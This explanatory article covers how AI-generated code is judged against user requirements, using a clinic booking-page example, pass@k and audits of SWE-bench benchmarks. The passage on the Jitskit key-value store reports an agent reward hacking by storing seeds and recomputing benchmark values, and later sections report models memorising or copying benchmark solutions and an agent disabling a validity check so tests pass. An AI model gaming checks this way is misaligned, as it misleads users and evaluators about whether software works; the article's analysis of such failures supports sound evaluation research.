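# Evaluating AI-generated code against requirements: how to measure whether generated software does what users asked for

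## What does it mean for generated software to do what the user asked?

Evaluating AI-generated code against requirements means determining whether the software does what the person who requested it wanted. Clients have always had to decide whether to accept what programmers delivered. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps to complete a task, have made this problem more pressing. They turn a short request into a whole program, and many of the people who make such requests never look at the code. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, connects this change with "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's term for describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the result with little or no review, which leaves the user to judge the program only by what it does.

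### From a request to a program in use

Suppose the manager of a small clinic types three sentences to a coding agent:

> We need a web page where patients can book an appointment at our clinic. They should pick a free half-hour slot on a weekday between 9:00 and 17:00, leave their name, email address and reason for the visit, and get a confirmation by email. Our receptionist needs a list of each day's bookings, and the page has to be quick on a phone.

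Behind these sentences lies the manager's intent: what she wants the software to do, including what she never wrote down. Nobody can check a program against the inside of her head, so someone (the manager, a developer or the agent itself) has to turn the request into requirements, which are stated conditions the software must meet. One reasonable attempt gives five:

1. The page offers only free half-hour slots that begin and end between 9:00 and 17:00, Monday to Friday.
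2. No two patients can book the same slot.
3. A patient who chooses a slot and enters a name, an email address and a reason for the visit receives a confirmation email with the date and time.
4. The receptionist can open a list of each day's bookings, with names and reasons.
5. The booking page loads within two seconds on a phone.

The list is already an interpretation. The manager never mentioned two seconds, and requirement 2 rests on the single word "free".

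Requirements 1 to 4 are functional, meaning they describe behaviour. Requirement 5 is a quality requirement, which sets how well the software must perform. For doubtful cases, the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's software engineering handbook, suggests imagining a computer with infinite speed and unlimited memory that costs nothing and never fails. Functional requirements are the ones a client would still have to state for that computer. The manager could drop the line about loading time, but she would still have to explain that two patients cannot share a slot.

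The request and the list of requirements both omit an important wish: only the clinic's staff should be able to see who has booked and why. The manager would think this too obvious to mention. Yet a program could meet all five requirements and still put the daily list at a web address that anyone can open. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* warns engineers that users leave important information unstated, and singles out safety and security as a topic where people tend to overlook requirements.

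Software with this fault is in use. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) reported that RedAccess, an Israeli security start-up, had found about 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other assets built with Lovable, Base44, Netlify and Replit, and that about 5,000 of them, a little over 1%, contained sensitive corporate information. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) lists a hospital application that exposed summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. The count does not distinguish builders who asked for privacy and did not get it from those who, like the clinic's manager, never mentioned it.

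Before anyone can check the agent's code, the requirements need to become a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check software against. Requirement 5 is not yet precise enough, because the result depends on which phone and connection the tester uses. The most common check is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the outcome with what should have happened. The test oracle is whatever determines whether the outcome is correct, which may be an expected value, a reference program, a rule or a person.

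A unit test checks one part of the program in isolation, such as the function that computes the free slots from a made-up calendar, and is usually written by the author of the code. An acceptance test checks how the delivered software behaves from the outside against a requirement, so that someone can decide whether to accept it. Developers often write acceptance tests in a fixed pattern: given that a patient has booked Tuesday at 10:00, when a second patient opens Tuesday's page, then the page does not offer 10:00. This test can fail even when every unit test passes, for example because nobody connected the slot function to the page. The pattern removes much of the vagueness of ordinary prose, but the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* points out that it does not by itself address requirements that nobody thought of.

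Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that software meets its stated requirements, from validation, which is checking that it meets the needs of the people it was built for. The usual reference is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives Boehm's wording as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The IEEE (2004) standard for the two activities also covers both conformity to requirements and fitness for the intended use. The booking page with the open list passes verification but fails validation. A page that confirms appointments by text message could do the reverse, since it breaks requirement 3 but the manager might like it better.

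### One instruction, two correct results

Even a request of a few words can be ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of asking for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Both results fit the request. A typical language model writes the first version, in Python `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`. That code runs without error and looks sensible, but it is wrong for a user who meant the second.

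The tester also has to choose a reading of the request, so testing does not settle what the user meant. If the user wanted [1,3,4] and the tester expects [1,2,3,4], the test passes the wrong program (a false acceptance) and fails the right one (a false rejection). If the test uses a list without repeats, such as [5,6,7], both programs return the same output and the test does not reveal the disagreement.

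Lahiri proposes writing the intended meaning as a condition that a computer can check. For the second reading, the condition is that a number is in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. The list [1,2,3,4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the input. This condition resolves the ambiguity but captures only part of what the user wants. It also accepts [4,3,1], which loses the original order, and even [1,1,3,4], which contains a new duplicate. Another condition would exclude that last result. Only the user knows whether the order matters, and Lahiri's general point is that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct.

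### Intent, requirements and the world in symbols

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for these relationships. It applies to the clinic example as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intent: what the responsible people want the software to do in use | A booking page whose bookings only staff can read |
| R | Requirements: the written, partial record of I | The five numbered conditions |
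| M | The environment that the check assumes | A stand-in email service that accepts every message |
| W | The real world in which the software runs | An email provider with a daily sending limit |
| P | The program, including its configuration | What the agent wrote |
| E | The evaluator: the procedure that accepts or rejects P | The acceptance tests |

An agent revises P until

E(P, R, M) = pass,

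while R, M and E stay fixed. The evaluator can be a test suite, a code review, a mathematical proof or some mixture of these. What the formula lacks is as important as what it contains: neither I nor W appears in it. Intent cannot simply be added, because on Krentsel and colleagues' definition it has no authoritative written form. As soon as the manager writes down her wish for privacy, the sentence belongs to R.

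Software can therefore pass and still disappoint in three ways. One is the requirement gap, the difference between I and R, which includes the open list of bookings. Krentsel and colleagues trace this gap to four causes. People omit things. They use words that others read differently, such as "remove duplicates". They make conflicting demands without ranking them, such as a strict limit on response time and encryption of every request. And they change their minds, or the law changes, after the requirements are written.

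The environment gap is the difference between M and W. (Krentsel and colleagues call it the "model gap", where "model" means a model of the surroundings, not a language model.) In testing, the clinic's page sends every confirmation because the stand-in service never rejects one. In use, the provider stops delivering emails once the day's quota is reached, so some patients get no confirmation. Requirement 3 was fine as written, but the test conditions left out the quota. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from traditional test engineering, where trials with trained nurses are not enough for a medical device that patients will operate themselves.

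The evaluation gap arises within the formula, when the check passes software that breaks a stated requirement under the conditions the check assumes. Suppose the agent's page offers a slot at 17:00, which violates requirement 1 because it would run until 17:30, and the tests only book morning slots. R is complete and M allows a patient to choose any slot on offer, but the software passes because no test books the 17:00 slot.

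Any of the three can produce a false acceptance, though a false acceptance does not always lead to harm. If the clinic never sends enough emails to reach the quota, nobody will notice the fault. A correctly accepted program can also cause trouble later if changes in its surroundings or its users' wishes make it wrong.

### The key-value store that stopped storing values

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-documented case of these gaps. It comes from a Berkeley group that shares members with the team behind the framework, and it presents Jitskit, a pipeline in which agents design, write and repeatedly improve a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The agents received one "card" listing the required behaviour, which corresponds to R, and two others describing the hardware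 and the expected traffic, which belong to M.

In an early run, an agent took such a card very literally. The specification set a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent's first viable program filled all 8 GB while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. The person who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. After the researchers added an explicit field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free. This requirement gap by omission was easy to notice because the program crashed.

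The next omission was harder to spot. After about twelve rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a sixfold jump in throughput, the number of operations per second, and the program passed its correctness checks. A reviewer found the gain surprising, read the code and discovered a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. YCSB, the standard benchmark used in the test, computes each value from the key and a small starting number, the seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each read, so the bytes it returned always matched the expected ones.

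The program was fast because the seeds fit in memory. Liu and colleagues give an example specification with 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values alone take up 25 GB, too much for that budget, but the seeds take up only 4 GB. The program was useless as a database because a customer's address cannot be computed from a customer number and a seed.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is that nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. The environment gap is that the benchmark used predictable values, while real clients send arbitrary ones. They find no evaluation gap, because the program met the written requirements under the assumed conditions. They also classify the failure as reward hacking, because the search selected the program for behaviour that raised its score but defeated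 the intent.

The division is not clean, because the example requirement card in Liu and colleagues' paper does state that a read returns the last value written. Recalculating values breaks that rule as soon as a client stores a value the program can't predict. If the card for this run contained the same line, the environment gap was the main cause of the failure, and unpredictable test values would have exposed the problem without any new requirement. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend values with hidden randomness that changes on every run, along with tests that restart the program or put its memory under pressure, so that it has to hold real data. Krentsel and colleagues would both add the storage requirement and change the benchmark.

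The diagnosis matters because each gap calls for a different repair. If a program breaks a stated requirement under the assumed conditions, developers fix the program and add the missing test. If the requirements permit something the client rejects, developers have to change the requirements first, because fixing only the program would allow the next agent to do the same thing again. For an environment gap, developers revisit their assumptions about real use. Additional reviewers, human or AI, provide limited help if they work from the same documents, because they check the program more closely but against the same incomplete list.

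### Why only the evaluation gap can be certified closed

Once R and M are fixed, the evaluator has everything needed to check whether P satisfies R in every situation M allows. A sound formal proof can establish this even when there are too many situations to test. Krentsel and colleagues therefore think the evaluation gap can be closed in principle. They argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed as long as the system operates in an open, changing world.

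To certify that the requirement gap is closed, one would have to show that the behaviours R permits are exactly those the responsible people would accept. Asking them about every possible behaviour fails because much of what they want is tacit, and they recognise a wrong result more easily than they can state the rule it breaks. Some preferences also form only when a case comes up. For example, a company may realise only after its agent has processed a first four-figure refund that it wants a human to approve such payments. There would also be no end of situations to ask about. A program that predicts people's judgments does not solve the problem, since two such programs can agree with every past judgment and still differ on the next.

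The environment gap is hard to close for a related reason. Reasoning within M cannot establish that M leaves out nothing important, because that depends on what lies outside M. Developers could test in the real world, but large outages and break-ins are too costly or dangerous to stage, and some conditions arise only after release. They could also describe the real world formally and prove the program correct against that description. But the description would be a new M, which might also omit something important, and the world would keep changing after it was written.

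This argument is about certificates and doesn't measure how wide the gaps are in ordinary projects. For a booking page with five requirements, an hour's conversation with the manager might well bring out nearly everything that matters, including who may read the list, though she still could not prove that nothing was missing.

Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions where both the intent and the relevant world have firm limits, as with a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the user only wants it to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, R can specify that exactly, and M can contain all 65,536 pairs and the rules of Boolean logic. Both outer gaps then close for that property. Anyone who also cares about the adder's power use or its behavior when it overheats has to extend R and M, and each extension can have gaps of its own.

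## How do hidden tests score generated code, and how often are the tests wrong?

Most programs accept too many possible inputs to test them all, so people who evaluate coding agents run the generated code on a limited set of tests. They usually hide these tests from the agent, which could otherwise write code that handles only the tested cases. The best-known scores for AI-written code come from hidden tests, and in 2026 several groups investigated how many of those tests are wrong.

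### Scoring a single function

Later benchmarks followed the pattern of HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a short description, such as "return the sum of all the odd elements at even positions" of a list, and the model writes the rest. The function counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem, an average of 7.7. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on code from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which already contained solutions to many published exercises.

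Earlier researchers had mostly compared the text of a generated program with the text of a reference solution. That works badly because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often got higher text-similarity scores than right ones. They also pointed out that developers judge code by tests and usually add new code to a project only once it passes them.

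A language model gives different answers to the same request, so a score has to state how many attempts it allows. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, the evaluator generates n attempts (at least k), counts the c attempts that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and three pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible sets of five attempts, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

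Treating 0.30 as the success rate and computing 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, underestimates the true value on average. This calculation assumes each attempt is put back before the next is drawn, so the same failure can be drawn twice.

The choice of k changes what the score means. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. But someone then has to find the working program among the hundred, and pass@k assumes they can use the hidden tests to do it. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the hidden tests were used to choose an attempt, but 44.5% when the choice was the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability. The clinic's manager has no hidden tests, so pass@1 is much closer to her situation.

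### Scoring a change to an existing project

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs, and *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such changes into a benchmark. On GitHub, a user reports a fault or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers merge if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests before and after the developer's changes and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

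An agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and it writes a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, all of which have to pass. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code, check whether the patch does what the issue asks. The pass-to-pass tests, which already passed on the old code, check whether the patch broke anything else. Each task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 further tests that check existing behaviour.

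The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so a partial fix scores the same as no patch (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026). (Benchmarks for whole applications often give credit for each requirement met instead.) The main score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks resolved. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of tasks.

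### False acceptance and false rejection

The verdict of the tests and the actual quality of a patch can combine in four ways:

| | The patch does what was wanted | The patch does not do what was wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **All hidden tests pass** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **At least one hidden test fails** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

Hidden tests accepted an incorrect fix for a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that creating the point (1, 2) in a certain mode crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither coordinate was imaginary. An agent called CodeStory stopped the crash by switching off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, whereas the human developer had repaired the check. CodeStory's fix passed the hidden tests, but the library now accepted points with imaginary coordinates.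 Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the error with one extra test that tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates.

A task from Django, a framework for building websites, gives an example of a false rejection. A user reported that a date field in a form crashed when somebody submitted an enormous year, month or day. The task was to stop the crash, but the issue didn't specify what the field should return. The hidden test requires the exact text "0-0-0". A developer could reasonably return the submitted values unchanged, as the field already does for other invalid dates. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that this fix stops the crash but fails the test.

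False rejections are harder to prove. One additional test can show that a passing patch is wrong, but a failing patch may actually be bad, and someone has to compare it with the loosely worded issue to find out. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit that partly solves this problem. Two AI models looked for faulty tests in 2,265 tasks of the same type, and a claim of false rejection was accepted only if a concrete alternative fix failed the tests when they were run. An AI model still had to judge whether the alternative fix was reasonable.

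### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench uses tests from real projects, mostly unchanged. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, report that the screening flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI drew 500 tasks from the remainder and called them SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted scores on it at nearly every major launch.

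OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) re-examines 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks to have serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked functions that the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had assorted problems.

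The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks audited, which were selected because a strong model kept failing them. People sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark, but it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Selecting tasks that a model failed was also a poor way to find false acceptances, because models tend to solve the tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

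OpenAI also found contamination, which means that the test problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests use but the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2".

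OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized, over up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID.

This was a search for examples, so it does not show how much contamination raises scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and reordering and rewriting parts of the code, without changing what the programs did. The scores of four models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks created after the models' release, scores stayed about the same under the same disguise, which suggests that it had not made the work much harder. Most of the four were small, cheap models, so the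 strongest models may not show a drop of the same size.

Contamination is worse when tests are overly strict. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce a function name or return value that the tests require but the issue doesn't state. A model working only from the issue has to guess it, so the score on such a task partly measures memorization.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

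In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which a team at the data company Scale AI had built with these problems in mind. The team (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*) took pairs of consecutive versions of a project, before and after a fix or a new feature, and used the newer version's tests. For the 731 public tasks, they chose projects whose licences might discourage AI companies from training on the code. Human writers filled gaps in the descriptions, added a list of requirements, and gave the function and class names that the tests use. The team also ran the tests three times and removed any that did not pass consistently. The tasks are larger than in the earlier benchmarks, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. GPT-5 had the highest initial score, 23.3%.

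Eight months later the best score was 80.3%, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too, as described in its July 2026 report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents with access to the project's code ran tests and studied failed attempts, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task, and together they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

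It sorted most of the problems into four types. Two of them also appeared in the February audit under other names, and its examples illustrate them well.

- Overly strict tests require details that the task leaves open. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails before any test has run.
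- Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer. One SymPy pull request fixed three faults in a function that finds roots. The benchmark's description covers one of the three, and the tests cover them all.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the request. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe a Django task in which the program has to hand over a database password as text. The original test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.
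- Misleading prompts point the agent to the wrong behaviour. One task specifies the layout of a table of contents down to the character and shows a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests expect two. An agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

Low coverage causes false acceptances, and the other three types mostly cause false rejections.

The two reviews differed most on low coverage. It was the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the AI-assisted review. OpenAI explains this only in general terms, saying that its agents and researcher labelled conservatively and that the engineers were more likely to give one task several labels.

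The procedures suggest a more specific reason, though OpenAI did not test it. When a test is too strict, a plausible patch fails with an error message about some name or value that the issue never mentioned, and the agents studied exactly this kind of evidence. A test that checks too little produces only a pass, so a reviewer has to start from the request and look for parts that no test covers. The engineers were well placed to do this because they formed their own judgment from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis.

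Even 9.4% may be too low, because both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter selected. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and for a similar share of a 150-task sample from SWE-Bench Pro.

### Why borrowed tests check things nobody asked for

A developer who fixes a fault usually writes the tests at about the same time. She knows what she called the new function and what it returns in odd cases, so her tests use that name and expect that value. This is good practice inside the project, where the tests are there to confirm that her change works and to detect whether a colleague later breaks it. Nobody expects a stranger to solve the same problem without seeing her code.

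Developers also settle many details outside the issue. They discuss them in pull request comments, follow project conventions, or fix neighbouring faults in the same change. A benchmark that pairs the original issue with the final tests leaves out these later decisions. The tests can then check for requirements the issue never stated, which reflect partly what the user wanted and partly what one developer happened to do.

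The same origin explains why the tests can be too weak. The developer wrote them to check one solution and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes that thirty different coding agents would make. For example, the developer's solution left the check for imaginary coordinates on, so the developer saw no need for a test that would fail if the check were switched off.

Deng and colleagues addressed this by adding the missing details to the task. This helps, but the agent then works from instructions derived from a finished solution, and few real clients could provide such instructions. They are also hard to write well. In the audit reported in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, only 184 of 588 attempts to add the missing requirement without revealing the solution passed the audit's checks.

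### How often the tests err

To estimate how often tests accept incorrect code, Wang and colleagues examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had an AI model write tests to find differences between each patch and the developer's fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. Different behaviour is often harmless, so they inspected a sample of 77 of these patches and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. From these results, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect and that this had raised the agents' scores by roughly six points.

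Yu and colleagues looked more aggressively for gaps in the tests. They had an AI model write incorrect patches that still passed, then wrote new tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of those rejections are debatable. In the Django example, Yu and colleagues' summary of the task does not mention non-text passwords, so their added test relies on an inference about what a careful developer would handle. They did include a step to loosen tests that were too specific. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' 11% counts only cases that human reviewers were sure about. A correct patch can still be unwelcome in a project, so METR, an independent evaluation group, asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed.

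Aggarwal and Hu give the most detailed figures on false rejection. They gave two AI models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable, correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both answers were no. On 206 tasks with a known answer, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. Those tasks were clear cases, so the method probably does worse on borderline ones. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The top 30 agents resolved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others.

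To check whether the flagged tasks were just hard, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the questionable requirements in the tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed there. The difference is evidence for the flags, but it doesn't show that all of the 61% are correct. One loosened pylint test, for example, would accept a plainly wrong fix. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the 33 to 60 extra tasks that each agent would gain as an upper limit.

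Datacurve, which makes a benchmark called DeepSWE, compared its tests with those of a competing benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. The SWE-Bench Pro tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and the AI judge can also be wrong.

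These percentages have different denominators. Datacurve's 8.5% is a share of wrong solutions, while Yu and colleagues' 19.8% is a share of accepted ones, so both could be right about the same benchmark. At Datacurve's error rates, if an agent correctly solves 60 of 100 tasks, the tests would reject about 14 of the 60 correct solutions and accept about 3 of the 40 wrong ones, giving a score of 49. The errors partly cancel in the total, but 17 or 18 individual verdicts are still wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether a particular patch works.

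### What tests are still good for

Nobody in this debate proposes to give up tests. If the project and its environment are kept fixed, the same patch should get the same verdict each time, and another laboratory can check the result. Tests also require little human labor to run. Thirty agents on 500 tasks produce up to 15,000 patches, which computers can test automatically, whereas OpenAI needed five engineers per task just to review 286 tasks. A faulty test can also be repaired, because it doesn't change between runs and anyone can run it to see what it rejects.

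Tests can also rank models if the gap between their scores is large. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of tasks in August 2024, and the best models reached 80.9% by early 2026. Using stronger tests and correcting for contamination would lower the later figure considerably, but much of the rise would probably remain.

Small gaps between agents' scores are less reliable. The top five agents in Yu and colleagues' study were originally within 2.4 points of each other. With 500 tasks and a score near 80%, the choice of tasks gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, even without faulty tests, so it is not very surprising that the leader dropped to fifth place under the stronger tests. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, 28 of the top 30 agents would change rank, some by as many as ten places.

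Coding agents' rankings sometimes change for reasons that have little to do with skill, such as a change of benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026, because some models had copied the right solution from a project's version history. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, which had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

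### Audit trails and the benchmarks in use

Companies choose tools by these scores, and most buyers never see an audit. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to keep the benchmark out of training data, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's audits would not meet this rule, because OpenAI published its conclusions without the labels for individual tasks.

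The second score would be the most useful part, because a buyer could see whether a model still leads on the sound tasks. But a published list of every hidden requirement could end up in training data, so publishing one suits benchmarks close to retirement better than new ones.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to private benchmarks, which have become more prominent. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation, along with a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal test whose contents it did not describe. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it gave a similar warning about its scores on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version, and it also included an internal coding evaluation. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-Bench Pro in July, it named no successor and asked for new benchmarks that experienced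 developers write specifically for testing models.

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. They also wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does, not how the agent built it. This removes the main source of false rejections but doesn't guarantee good coverage.

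## How is a whole application scored requirement by requirement?

SWE-bench gives each patch a single verdict, which suits a single repair. But a whole application does many things, and a single verdict would score a booking page with one wrong slot the same as a page that never opens. Evaluators therefore usually split the request into requirements, check each one and combine the results into a score. The same program's score can differ by tens of points depending on how they split the request and combine the results.

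### Turning a request into a checkable list

A requirement is easy to score if a program can only meet it or fail it. The clinic's requirement 3 is not like that. It asks for a confirmation email with the date and time after a patient fills in the form, and a program could save the booking but send no email, or send one with the wrong time. An evaluator would split it:

- 3a. When a patient submits a free slot, a name, an email address and a reason, the program saves the booking.
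- 3b. The program then sends an email to the address the patient entered.
- 3c. The email gives the date and time of the booked slot.

The request doesn't specify how finely to split it into requirements, and the evaluator's choice also determines how much each part of the application counts. If the evaluator writes one requirement for each of the four things a patient enters and one for the email, a page with a complete form that never sends the email would meet 80% of them.

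Next, the evaluator records which requirements depend on which. The program can't confirm a booking (3b) that it failed to save (3a), and the receptionist's list (requirement 4) would be empty. One fault in the code that saves bookings can therefore cause several checks to fail, and a developer who can see the dependencies knows to look there first.

Each requirement then needs a check. This can be a test that operates the page in a browser, a command whose output must match expected text, or a comparison of files. If none of these works, a person or an AI judge decides whether the requirement is met.

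### One requirement as a browser test

In behaviour-driven development, teams describe what software should do from the user's side, in sentences that a client can read and a computer can run. The usual format, Gherkin, uses the given/when/then pattern. A scenario for requirement 1, which limits appointments to the hours between 9:00 and 17:00, might look like this:

```gherkin
Scenario: The last appointment ends when the clinic closes
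  Given the clinic has no bookings on 15 December 2026
  When a patient opens the booking page for that day
  Then the first slot on offer is 09:00
  And the last slot on offer is 16:30
```

A programmer (or an AI model) then writes a short Python function for each kind of line:

```python
@given("the clinic has no bookings on 15 December 2026")
def empty_day(context):
    context.calendar.clear("2026-12-15")

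@when("a patient opens the booking page for that day")
def open_page(context):
    context.page.goto(context.url + "/book?date=2026-12-15")
    context.slots = context.page.get_by_test_id("free-slot").all_inner_texts()

@then("the first slot on offer is {time}")
def check_first(context, time):
    assert context.slots[0] == time

@then("the last slot on offer is {time}")
def check_last(context, time):
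    assert context.slots[-1] == time
```

A tool called Behave reads the scenario and, for each line, runs the function whose text matches it. The second function opens the page in a real browser and collects the times offered. The last two compare them with the expected times. If the page offers a slot at 17:00, the last comparison fails, so this test would catch the fault that the morning-only tests missed.

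The test also assumes a particular form of web address and the label "free-slot" on each time, neither of which the clinic's manager mentioned. A correct page that uses another label would fail, as working code did in the pylint task. The evaluator has to give the agent these details or use a check that doesn't need them.

One scenario rarely covers a requirement. A page that takes bookings on Saturdays would still pass this one, so requirement 1 needs at least a second scenario for the weekend and probably a third for slots that are already taken.

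### How the main benchmarks build and check their lists

*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has scenarios of this kind for 46 web applications, including calculators and small games, from popular GitHub projects. AI agents drafted the requirements from each project's code, and human reviewers checked the drafts against what the program did. Agents then drafted the scenarios, five testing experts revised them, and another agent turned them into Python. The benchmark has 244 requirements, 2 to 11 per project, and 703 scenarios, all of which the original programs pass. The team also gave buttons and other page elements fixed labels so the same tests can run on every agent's version.

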